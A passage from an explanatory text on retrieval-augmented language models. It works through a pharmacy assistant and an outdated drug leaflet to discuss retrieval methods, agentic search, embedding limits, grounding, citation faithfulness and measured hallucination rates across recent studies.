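$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \, p_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}), \qquad p(z \mid x) \propto e^{d(z) \cdot q(x)}$$

Suppose that a model in such a system gives "30" a probability of only 0.10 when it has no documents. The retriever finds the new pelmirol leaflet, with a weight of 0.7, and the old one, which nobody deleted, with a weight of 0.3. With the new leaflet the model gives "30" a probability of 0.9, and with the old one 0.2. The average is

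$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

The weights reflect how well each leaflet matches the question, not whether it is current. If the old leaflet matched better and the weights were reversed, "30" would get only 0.41.

Averaging at every token can also blend documents. Suppose the daily amount is split into two doses in the old leaflet and taken all at once in the new one. The model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 with the old leaflet and 0.1 with the new one. Averaging token by token gives the answer "30 mg, in two doses" a probability of 0.69 × 0.34, or about 0.23, although neither leaflet supports it. Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that averages over whole answers, so each answer has to come from one passage. That version gives the blended answer a probability of about 0.12. Blending is useful when an answer needs several documents, and the token-by-token version was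 better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts.

The team tested how much the documents controlled the answers by swapping the document store. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With a copy of Wikipedia from the right year, it named about 70% of the office holders correctly. With the 2018 copy it named 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 copy it named 4% of the 2018 leaders. The model's weights were the same throughout. Leaving an outdated document in the store could therefore reduce accuracy about as much as replacing it would improve it.

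Nearest-neighbour language models, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, use stored text differently. Their store has an entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry pairs the model's internal state just before the token with the token itself. When the model is about to write, the system looks up the stored states closest to the current one, 1,024 of them in the experiments, and turns the tokens that followed them into a second distribution. If $\delta_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$ and $y_i$ is the token that followed it, then

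$$p_{\text{near}}(y) \propto \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} e^{-\delta_i}, \qquad p(y) = \lambda \, p_{\text{near}}(y) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_\theta(y)$$

The best λ was 0.25 for text like the model's training data and 0.65 for a different kind of text. If the neighbours from the pharmacy's leaflets give "30" a probability of 0.9 and the model alone gives it 0.10, the mixture gives it 0.30 when λ is 0.25 and 0.62 when λ is 0.65. The method helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with a store built from 3 billion, predicted new Wikipedia text better than a model trained on the 3 billion. Because the developer sets λ directly, the method gives unusually precise control over how much the stored text counts, whether the store holds leaflets or examples of toxic and non-toxic writing.

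Most current systems put the chosen passages in the context together and leave the rest to attention, the part of a model that lets earlier tokens influence later ones. At each position $t$, an attention unit computes a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{m}}}$$

The vectors $q_t$, $k_j$ and $v_j$, each with $m$ numbers, come from the model's internal states. After the model has written "The maximum daily dose is", some units will have a $q_t$ that matches the $k_j$ of the number in the leaflet. The $v_j$ of that number then makes up most of the sum, which raises the probability of "30".

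In Lewis and colleagues' system, the model never sees the two leaflets together. If both are in the context, the model can compare their dates and ignore the old one. But the developer then has no single number like 0.7 or λ to read or adjust, so it is harder to find out how much each leaflet influenced the answer.

### Letting the model search

So far the system has searched once, using the customer's own words. Many assistants in 2026 let the model direct the search instead, and *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses more than 14 million real search requests of this kind. The developer describes a search tool in the context. When the model writes a request in the required format, the software runs the search, adds the results to the context and lets the model continue. The results can change what the model searches for next. If the customer mentions a child, for example, the model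 might search for "pelmirol dose", find only the adult dose, and then try "pelmirol children".

The tool's description can be specific. In *A-RAG* (2026), the description of a keyword tool includes an instruction to use at most three words per search term. It lists "Albert Einstein" as a good term and "the person who invented the telephone" as a bad one.

Developers can also train a model to search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning. The model searches while it writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if its final answer is correct, so nobody has to label good and bad searches. But a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to search sparingly, and *SAAS* (2026) reports that models trained this way tend to search too much. Developers can also limit the number of searches. The experiments in *Search When Needed,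 Proceed When Reliable* (2026) allow at most four per question, each returning three passages.

For the pharmacy, searching too little is more dangerous than searching too much. Some earlier systems, such as FLARE, searched when the model's confidence was low. That rule would fail for pelmirol, because the model is confident in the old figure. A model that has learned when to search could fail in the same way if its training questions seldom involved facts that had recently changed. It would be safer for the system to search on every question about a dose.

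Repeated searching also changes which retriever is good enough. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave models separate tools to search with BM25, browse further down the results, and open a document. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed store of documents. In an earlier set-up that returned five documents per search, GPT-5 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 73.0% with embeddings. With the new tools and BM25, it reached 74.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%.

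Part of the improvement came from tuning BM25 for long documents. Hsu and colleagues set $k_1$ to 25, so that ten mentions of a word count more than seven times as much as one. The result seems to contradict Cuconasu and colleagues, who found BM25 far behind embeddings, but the system they tested searched only once. A model that can search again after poor results can try different words until it finds the ones in the document. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) likewise found exact word search ahead of embeddings on 116 questions about past conversations, though many of the answers appear word for word in the text, which favours exact search.

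With GPT-5.5, the searches in Hsu and colleagues' system returned 94.7% of the documents that the questions required, somewhere in ranked lists of up to 1,000. The model previewed excerpts from only 73.6% of the required documents, so about a fifth were in the results but never viewed. It opened or cited 58.9%, though an excerpt is sometimes enough. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) proposes narrowing this kind of gap by having the model write short programs that filter and rank the results. This method had the highest success rate with all five models tested on one benchmark, and with four of the five on BrowseComp-Plus.

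### When everything fits in the context

A model with a long enough context may not need a retriever. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 46 short documents and 1,000 questions in a single prompt and asked which documents answered each question. It got every question right. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right documents when it could return only two per question. A pharmacy with 46 short leaflets could include them all in every prompt.

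Putting every document in the context doesn't work for large stores. The 100,195 BrowseComp-Plus documents average 5,179 words, or about 519 million words in total, and a context of a million tokens would hold well under 1% of that. Even the pharmacy's 3,000 leaflets, at 2,000 words each, would be far too long to fit. Including everything also means processing far more text than the question requires. And if the store held customers' records as well as leaflets, the neighbour's prescriptions would be in the context of every conversation. A retrieval step lets the system check who is asking before it adds a record.

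### Where the chain can break

Even a perfect reader would give a wrong or incomplete answer if the right passage never reached it, or reached it in fragments. The chain can break in several places before the model writes anything:

| Fault | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is absent | No leaflet in the store gives the children's dose | Add the missing document |
| The retriever misses it | The right passage ranks sixth and the system passes on five | Return more passages, rerank them, or search again |
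| The software cuts it badly | "Pelmirol for children" ends one passage and the dose begins the next | Cut at headings, or repeat the title in every passage |
| Distractors bury it | Four passages about similar drugs arrive with the right one | Rerank more strictly and pass on fewer |

Ni and colleagues point out that these faults add up. If the store, the cutting, the retriever and the model's reading each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, all four succeed only about 81% of the time. To locate the fault, developers often measure recall, the share of the needed passages that the retriever returns. A model can sometimes answer without the needed passage because it already knows the answer. Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when the answer was in none of the retrieved passages. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore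 goes slightly too far in arguing that no amount of reasoning can make up for a needed passage that falls below the cut-off. The argument does hold for pelmirol, because the model knows only the old limit.

Distractors are hard to avoid because the passages that mislead a model nearly answer the question, and a good retriever ranks such passages highly. Cuconasu and colleagues measured this by giving a model one irrelevant passage at a time and telling it to answer from the passage or abstain. They called a passage a hard distractor if the model's probability of abstaining was below 20%. When they retrieved passages using embeddings, the top ten results included at least one hard distractor for more than 60% of questions. Placing one hard distractor among five passages lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Better retrievers found more of the right passages but also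 more distracting ones, as *The Distracting Effect* (2025) also describes.

A long context could do harm simply by being long, so Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated length from distraction. They took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. These were either on the same topic without containing the answer, or on unrelated topics. The table shows the accuracy with four documents added:

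| Model | Source document alone | Four unrelated documents added | Four on the same topic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |

Documents on the same topic did more harm in two of the three models. The effects are small, and only the effect for gpt-5-mini is reasonably firm, but they suggest that a pharmacy should worry more about leaflets for similar drugs than about the total amount of text.

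### The limits of a single vector

Some misses might be unavoidable. An embedding model has to squeeze everything about a document into one vector, and Weller and colleagues proved that this restricts which documents it can return together. Suppose there are $n$ documents and every set of $k$ of them is the right result for some question. For each set there must be a question vector that scores its $k$ documents above all the others by at least $2\gamma$. If all the vectors have length 1 and contain $d$ numbers, then

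$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The proof compares volumes. Question vectors that are close together give every document nearly the same score, so two vectors that return different sets by the required margin must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around these vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most $((1 + \gamma)/\gamma)^d$ small ones.

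With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and a million documents, a system needs vectors of at least 12 numbers to be able to return any possible pair. It needs at least 425 numbers for any set of 100 documents, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web search engines typically use fewer than 1,000. The true requirements are probably higher, because even when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, they needed more than 18 numbers for pairs from 100 documents, while the formula gives 4. The customer who wants one dose is far from this limit, but it could matter to a pharmacist who asks for every medicine that contains lactose or interacts with alcohol, since almost any set of leaflets could be the right answer to some question like that.

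The team tested real embedding models on LIMIT, a simple dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" that each have exactly two right answers. The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents among their top 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. When the team replaced words with synonyms in a version with 46 documents, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models.

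The vectors in the LIMIT tests were probably long enough, so the theorem probably doesn't explain the models' failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per vector were enough for the 46-document version when they set the vectors directly, yet models with thousands of numbers per vector failed it. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the stored document vectors unchanged in 20 datasets and used the known answers to calculate a very good vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents, while the vectors that embedding models produced from the actual questions rarely found more than 50%.

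So a vector that would find the leaflet almost always exists, but it is hard to get a model to produce it from the customer's words. Fine-tuning did not solve this on LIMIT, where a fine-tuned model found every right document for its training questions but only 6.8% of them for new questions. Wikum and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a small network could find every right document, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. The 95% is therefore an upper limit, and better training may not get close to it.

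One alternative is to store a vector for every token of a document. For each token of the question, the retriever finds the best match in the document, then adds up the scores of those matches. On new LIMIT questions, a fine-tuned model of this kind found 99.8% of the right documents. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections, single vectors would have to be exponentially long to rank documents correctly, while a modest number of vectors per document is enough. Storing a vector for every token takes much more space, but a pharmacy with 3,000 leaflets would easily have room for the vectors.

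### The position of a passage

In 2023, the position of the relevant passage in the context seemed to matter a great deal. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that models often did best when the passage came at the beginning or end and much worse when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5, the drop could exceed 20 percentage points. A 2025 paper with the same main title attributes the pattern to training, in which some tasks depend on early text and others on recent text.

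The effect is much smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the document with the answer at five different positions among 20 and asked 500 questions in each language. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for models answering without extended reasoning:

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
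|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 3.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A difference of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and some of that difference may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in two DeepSeek models, accuracy varied less across positions.

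The other 19 documents in that test were random, whereas a real retriever also returns distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several orderings of passages from real retrievers, including one that put the top-ranked passages where the model used them best. None was significantly better than a random order. A favourable position strengthens distractors as well as relevant passages, and retrievers rank both highly, so the two effects roughly cancel. The pharmacy would probably gain more by deleting the old pelmirol leaflet than by moving the new one to the top. If it runs a very small model, it should still test the order on its own questions.

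## Grounding: whether the answer follows from the documents

An answer is grounded if the documents in the context support everything it states. Retrieval makes grounded answers possible but doesn't guarantee them. Even after the pharmacy has deleted the old pelmirol leaflet and its retriever reliably puts the new one in the context, the assistant might write "30 mg a day, or 45 mg under medical supervision", although the leaflet mentions no such exception. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the documents that support it are wrong.

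### Grounded, true and correctly cited

Many assistants name a source after each statement, which adds another way to be wrong. A statement is correctly cited if the named source exists and supports it. An answer about the pelmirol limit can be grounded, true or correctly cited without being either of the others:

| Answer | Documents in the context | Source cited | Grounded? | True? | Correctly cited? |
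|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 mg" | The new leaflet | The new leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "40 mg" | The old leaflet and one for another drug | The other drug's leaflet | Yes | No | No |
| "30 mg" | Only leaflets for other drugs | One of those leaflets | No | Yes | No |
| "40 mg" | Only leaflets for other drugs | An old handbook, recalled from training, that does give 40 mg | No | No | Yes |
| "50 mg" | The new leaflet | The new leaflet | No | No | No |

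If the pharmacy lets the assistant cite only the supplied documents, every correctly cited statement is also grounded, so the handbook case cannot arise.

An answer can be grounded even if the model didn't get it from the documents. The model may have written "30" from memory and then found a leaflet to cite. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on one open model in which up to 57% of citations were added this way. The customer gets the right dose either way, but if the leaflet changes, a model that answers from memory will still give the old dose.

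Some studies of hallucination count only false statements, some count any statement that its source does not support, and some count both. The rates they report therefore range from 1% to more than 50%, often without contradicting one another.

### Five premises

The claim that retrieval prevents hallucination rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The document store contains a passage that answers the question.
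2. The retriever fetches it.
3. That passage, and any other that the answer relies on, is true.
4. The model uses the passage.
5. The model adds nothing that the passages do not support.

If all five hold, the answer can't contain a hallucination. But each sometimes fails, and no retriever can guarantee the last two. If each holds for 95% of questions, independently of the others, all five hold for only about 77%. The answers to the other 23% could contain hallucinations, but they won't all be wrong, because the model may have learned the dose in training or may respond that it can't find it.

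The five premises probably don't fail independently. A rarely used drug is more likely to have no leaflet in the store, to cause retrieval errors and to be unfamiliar to the model, so several premises may fail on the same question. All five would hold for 95% of questions if the failures always coincided, and for 75% (1 − 5 × 0.05) if they never did, so the estimate of 77% is close to the worst case.

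Walters and colleagues found that outdated answers and citations that contradict the answer do tend to occur together. They collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' reported training cut-offs, such as a footballer's club or the wording of a drug label, and asked search-connected models about them. Among 727 citations in answers to open questions, 33 belonged to outdated answers and 33 were to pages that contradicted the answer. Both faults occurred in 27 citations, compared with about 1.5 expected if they were independent. Part of this overlap follows from the definitions, since an outdated answer that cites an up-to-date page will contradict it.

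Other failures seem to occur together less often than they would by chance. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) graded 761,495 citations on whether the page's purpose suited the question, whether the page was a suitable type of source, and whether the citing sentence reflected the page's content. The paper's totals imply that about 6.6% of citations both misrepresented the page and used an unsuitable type of source, whereas independence would give 8.3%. The paper concludes that the three faults are independent because 0.42% of citations had all three, exactly the product of the separate rates, but that match doesn't establish independence for each pair of faults.

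A developer can avoid the assumption altogether by measuring each step only on the questions that got through the steps before it. The product of those rates is the overall rate, whether or not the failures are related:

$$P(1, 2, 3, 4, 5) = P(1)\, P(2 \mid 1)\, P(3 \mid 1, 2)\, P(4 \mid 1, 2, 3)\, P(5 \mid 1, 2, 3, 4)$$

The pharmacy would check whether the model uses the leaflet, counting only the questions for which the right leaflet was in the model's context.

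### Errors with search and without

Shuster and colleagues reported as early as 2021 that retrieval made chatbots hallucinate less. The direct way to measure the effect is to ask the same model the same questions with and without search. For GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI had its models write biographies of notable people (the FActScore test) and detailed explanations of broad concepts (part of a test called LongFact). Its o3 model then listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, from the charts that OpenAI published for browsing off and OpenAI for browsing on:

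| Model | Biographies, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | Concepts, browsing off | Concepts, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Browsing removed roughly three quarters or more of the errors in biographies, which contain many dates and places that a model may never have learned. It helped much less with explanations of concepts, where o4-mini made slightly more errors with browsing than without. Training mattered at least as much as browsing, since gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors in biographies than o3 did with it.

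Ordinary questions are harder than these tests. In conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. For o3, the rates were 12.7% and 22.0%. The automated grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and judged that the grader had usually caught a real error that the humans missed, so the reported rates may be close to the true ones.

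All of these figures measure whether claims are true. They can't show whether a correct claim came from a retrieved page or from the model's weights.

Search helps most when the answer is too new to be in the model's weights. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, gave the current answer to 23% of Walters and colleagues' open questions. With its normal web search, it was right 94% of the time, excluding questions it declined to answer. The pelmirol limit is also too new to be in the weights, so the pharmacy could expect a similarly large gain from search.

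The gain is smaller on questions that need detailed support from specialised documents. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge opened the sources, including PDF files, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or didn't support it. For programming, the judge counted answers that used packages or functions that don't exist.

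With web search, the average rate fell from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. On medical guidelines, the closest material to the pharmacy's leaflets, it fell from 86% to 29% for Opus 4.5 and from 74% to 49% for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming.

These rates are far above OpenAI's partly because the questions are deliberately obscure and partly because a true claim counts as a failure if the cited source doesn't support it. Both models are also about a year old. The long conversations contribute too, because the model's earlier answers become part of its context and it can then treat its own mistakes as sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

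### Commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling assistants in 2023 and 2024 that search their collections of cases, statutes and commentary. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

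The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing a source. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48 answers (a kappa of 0.77).

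| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so the first premise often failed. In most of those cases it gave an incomplete answer, which is much less dangerous than an invented one.

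LexisNexis's advertisement was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case that a different judge had decided.

Since the tools list the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could often work out why an answer was hallucinated. The table shows how often each cause contributed, and one answer can have several causes.

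| Cause | Premise that failed | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 2 | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 3 | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The tool misread or misreasoned | 4 or 5 | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The tool agreed with a mistaken user | 5 | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Matching the causes to premises is approximate, but it suggests that the products needed different fixes. Better retrieval would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw often found a relevant case but described it wrongly, once stating the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for error.

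An answer can be grounded and still false if its source does not apply. Some of the sources in the study by Magesh and colleagues described rules that a later court had overturned, and others came from the wrong jurisdiction. The study did not count answers based on these sources as grounded, because lawyers use the word to mean supported by the law in force. Many of these answers would be grounded in the computer-science sense, which the pelmirol table uses. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a similar fault in general chatbots, several of which presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. For the third premise to hold, a passage has to be true for the person asking, so a leaflet for adults isn't good enough for a question about a child.

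GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more than any of the three products, so retrieval probably did help. The comparison slightly favours the products, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The questions were also harder than those in typical legal research, and the tests date from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after its product was tested. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the companies' late-2026 products hallucinate, but they did refute the advertising of the time.

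### Passages that do not settle the question

Suppose a customer asks for the children's dose of pelmirol and the retriever returns the adult leaflet. The leaflet is relevant, but it doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise criterion than relevance. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer to it follows from the passages supplied.

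Context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. The old pelmirol leaflet is sufficient for the question about the daily limit because "40 mg" follows from it. The old and new leaflets together are sufficient if both are dated, but not if neither is, because the model then has no basis for choosing between them. Checking for sufficiency doesn't require the right answer, so software can do it before the assistant replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

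Joren and colleagues used this check to sort questions from three public datasets. The results can be hard to predict from the quality of retrieval alone. Even in Musique, a dataset that comes with its own supporting passages, 55% of questions had insufficient context. On such questions the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Having passages in the context also made them less willing to abstain overall:

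| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is welcome, because the passages did answer many of the questions. The rest is dangerous, because a model that would have declined to give the children's dose may reply "30 mg" when given a leaflet for adults. The researchers suggest that any added text makes a model more confident, though they did not test that explanation separately.

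One remedy would be to make the assistant abstain whenever the context is insufficient. This would lose many correct answers, since leading models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. Most of those answers probably came from knowledge in the weights. In other cases the model had a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly, or it combined a passage with something it already knew. The strict rule may still be right for questions about doses.

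Joren and colleagues tried something less drastic. They gave a small statistical model two inputs, the sufficiency label $s$ (1 or 0) and the language model's own estimate $c$ of the chance that its answer was right. From these it predicted the risk of a hallucination:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 c)$$

The system answers only if the predicted risk is below a threshold the developer chooses. Among the answers it gave, the share that were correct was 2% to 10% higher than when using the model's confidence alone. A pharmacy could set a very low threshold for questions about doses and a higher one for questions about opening hours. The sufficiency label did not improve results for Google's Gemma model on Musique, because the model's accuracy there was so low that its own confidence already predicted most of the errors.

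The models also gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, and usually did so more often than they abstained. Some of these errors may come from disagreements between the passage and the dataset's official answer. Others arose because the model failed to combine the information it was given.

Grounding benchmarks isolate that last step by supplying the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which each example has a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Its designers avoided requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics. The first two premises therefore hold by design, and the third doesn't matter because the test doesn't measure whether the document is true.

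According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on this test, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. All three did better on the benchmark's web-search questions, at 77.7%, 83.8% and 73.2%, even though those involve more steps that can go wrong. This is probably because the answers are shorter. If a single unsupported statement is enough to fail a response, a model that grounds 98% of its statements will pass only about two thirds of the time when it writes 20 of them. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by having its assistant answer a dose question in one sentence.

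### Citations that do not support the sentence

Citations are supposed to let readers check an answer, but few readers do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A citation that doesn't support its sentence can therefore do more harm than no citation, because it makes the claim look as if someone has checked it.

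Early systems were poor at grounding their answers. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that on ALCE, a benchmark from 2023, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. In the largest recent measurement, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to personal finance, to ten search-connected models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages and had a language model compare each citing sentence with the page it cited.

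In 30.6% of cases, the sentence did not reflect the page it cited, usually because the page did not contain what the sentence stated. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. None of the ten models did well at both representing sources faithfully and choosing suitable ones. GPT-5 had a rate of 42.3%, but it often cited official institutions, and only 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable types of source. The Claude Haiku model represented its sources far more faithfully, but nearly a third of its citations were to blogs and social media, and 30.1% were to unsuitable types of source.

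The pharmacy chooses its own documents, so it largely controls whether its sources are suitable, and Claude Haiku would be a better choice for it than GPT-5. An assistant that searches the open web for medical advice needs both suitable sources and answers that follow from them. Unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in fields such as health and finance as in the others.

The 30.6% figure is somewhat uncertain because the researchers could download only 58% of the cited URLs, and a page may have changed after the model read it. Their automated judge was also an older model, gpt-4o-mini, although it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.8 or higher). An unsupported sentence can also be true, as the guess of "30 mg" was.

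Walters and colleagues report much lower rates, from 1.0% to 9.4% across seven model configurations. The two results are compatible. Walters and colleagues counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer, not if the page merely failed to mention the claim. They also asked about single facts, whereas Seo and colleagues' questions called for long explanations with many citations.

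Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues measured the two separately on questions about research papers:

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Content the source does not support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
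| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, references failed about a fifth as often, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support in the source. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. The models had access to only a title and perhaps a summary, but still wrote about the papers' details. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

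Invented references are also easier to catch than real ones that don't support the sentence citing them. As *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, software can check whether a web address exists. A person or a model has to read the page to find out whether it supports the sentence. Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content.

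News organisations have found similar problems in how AI assistants handle their reporting. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant fault in 45% of answers. Sourcing faults were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of accuracy. Much of the sourcing problem came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. In a later test, reported in Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026), chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by foreign governments, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

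Many bad citations seem to arise because the model has not read the page it cites. A search returns a list of results with short excerpts, and the model can answer from those without opening anything. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 54% of its ordinary web searches. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own website.

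When Walters and colleagues gave all the models the same fixed search results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. That difference could partly reflect which questions the models chose to read about. A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers asked three models to check outdated claims about sport, first with the right Wikipedia page somewhere in the search results and then with the same page already in the context. Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times out of 50 when it had to find the page, and never when the page was already in the context. Gpt-oss-20b accepted it 11 times out of 47 when it had to find the page, and once out of 50 when it didn't.

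The pharmacy can get the same benefit by having its software insert the full section on doses instead of a list of search results. This won't be enough for every model. Qwen3-8b, the smallest of the three, accepted the outdated claim 16 times out of 49 when it had to search, and still accepted it 8 times with the correct page in its context.

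## Conflict: when the documents contradict the model's training

Qwen3-8b sometimes relied too much on its training, accepting an outdated claim even with the correct page in its context. A model can also rely too much on its documents. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant learned in training that the limit for pelmirol is 40 mg, but the leaflet in its context gives 30 mg. The regulator may have lowered the limit, or "30" may be a misprint. The model receives the same text in either case. If it always follows the leaflet, it will accept the misprint as well as the correction, and if it always relies on its training, it will reject both.

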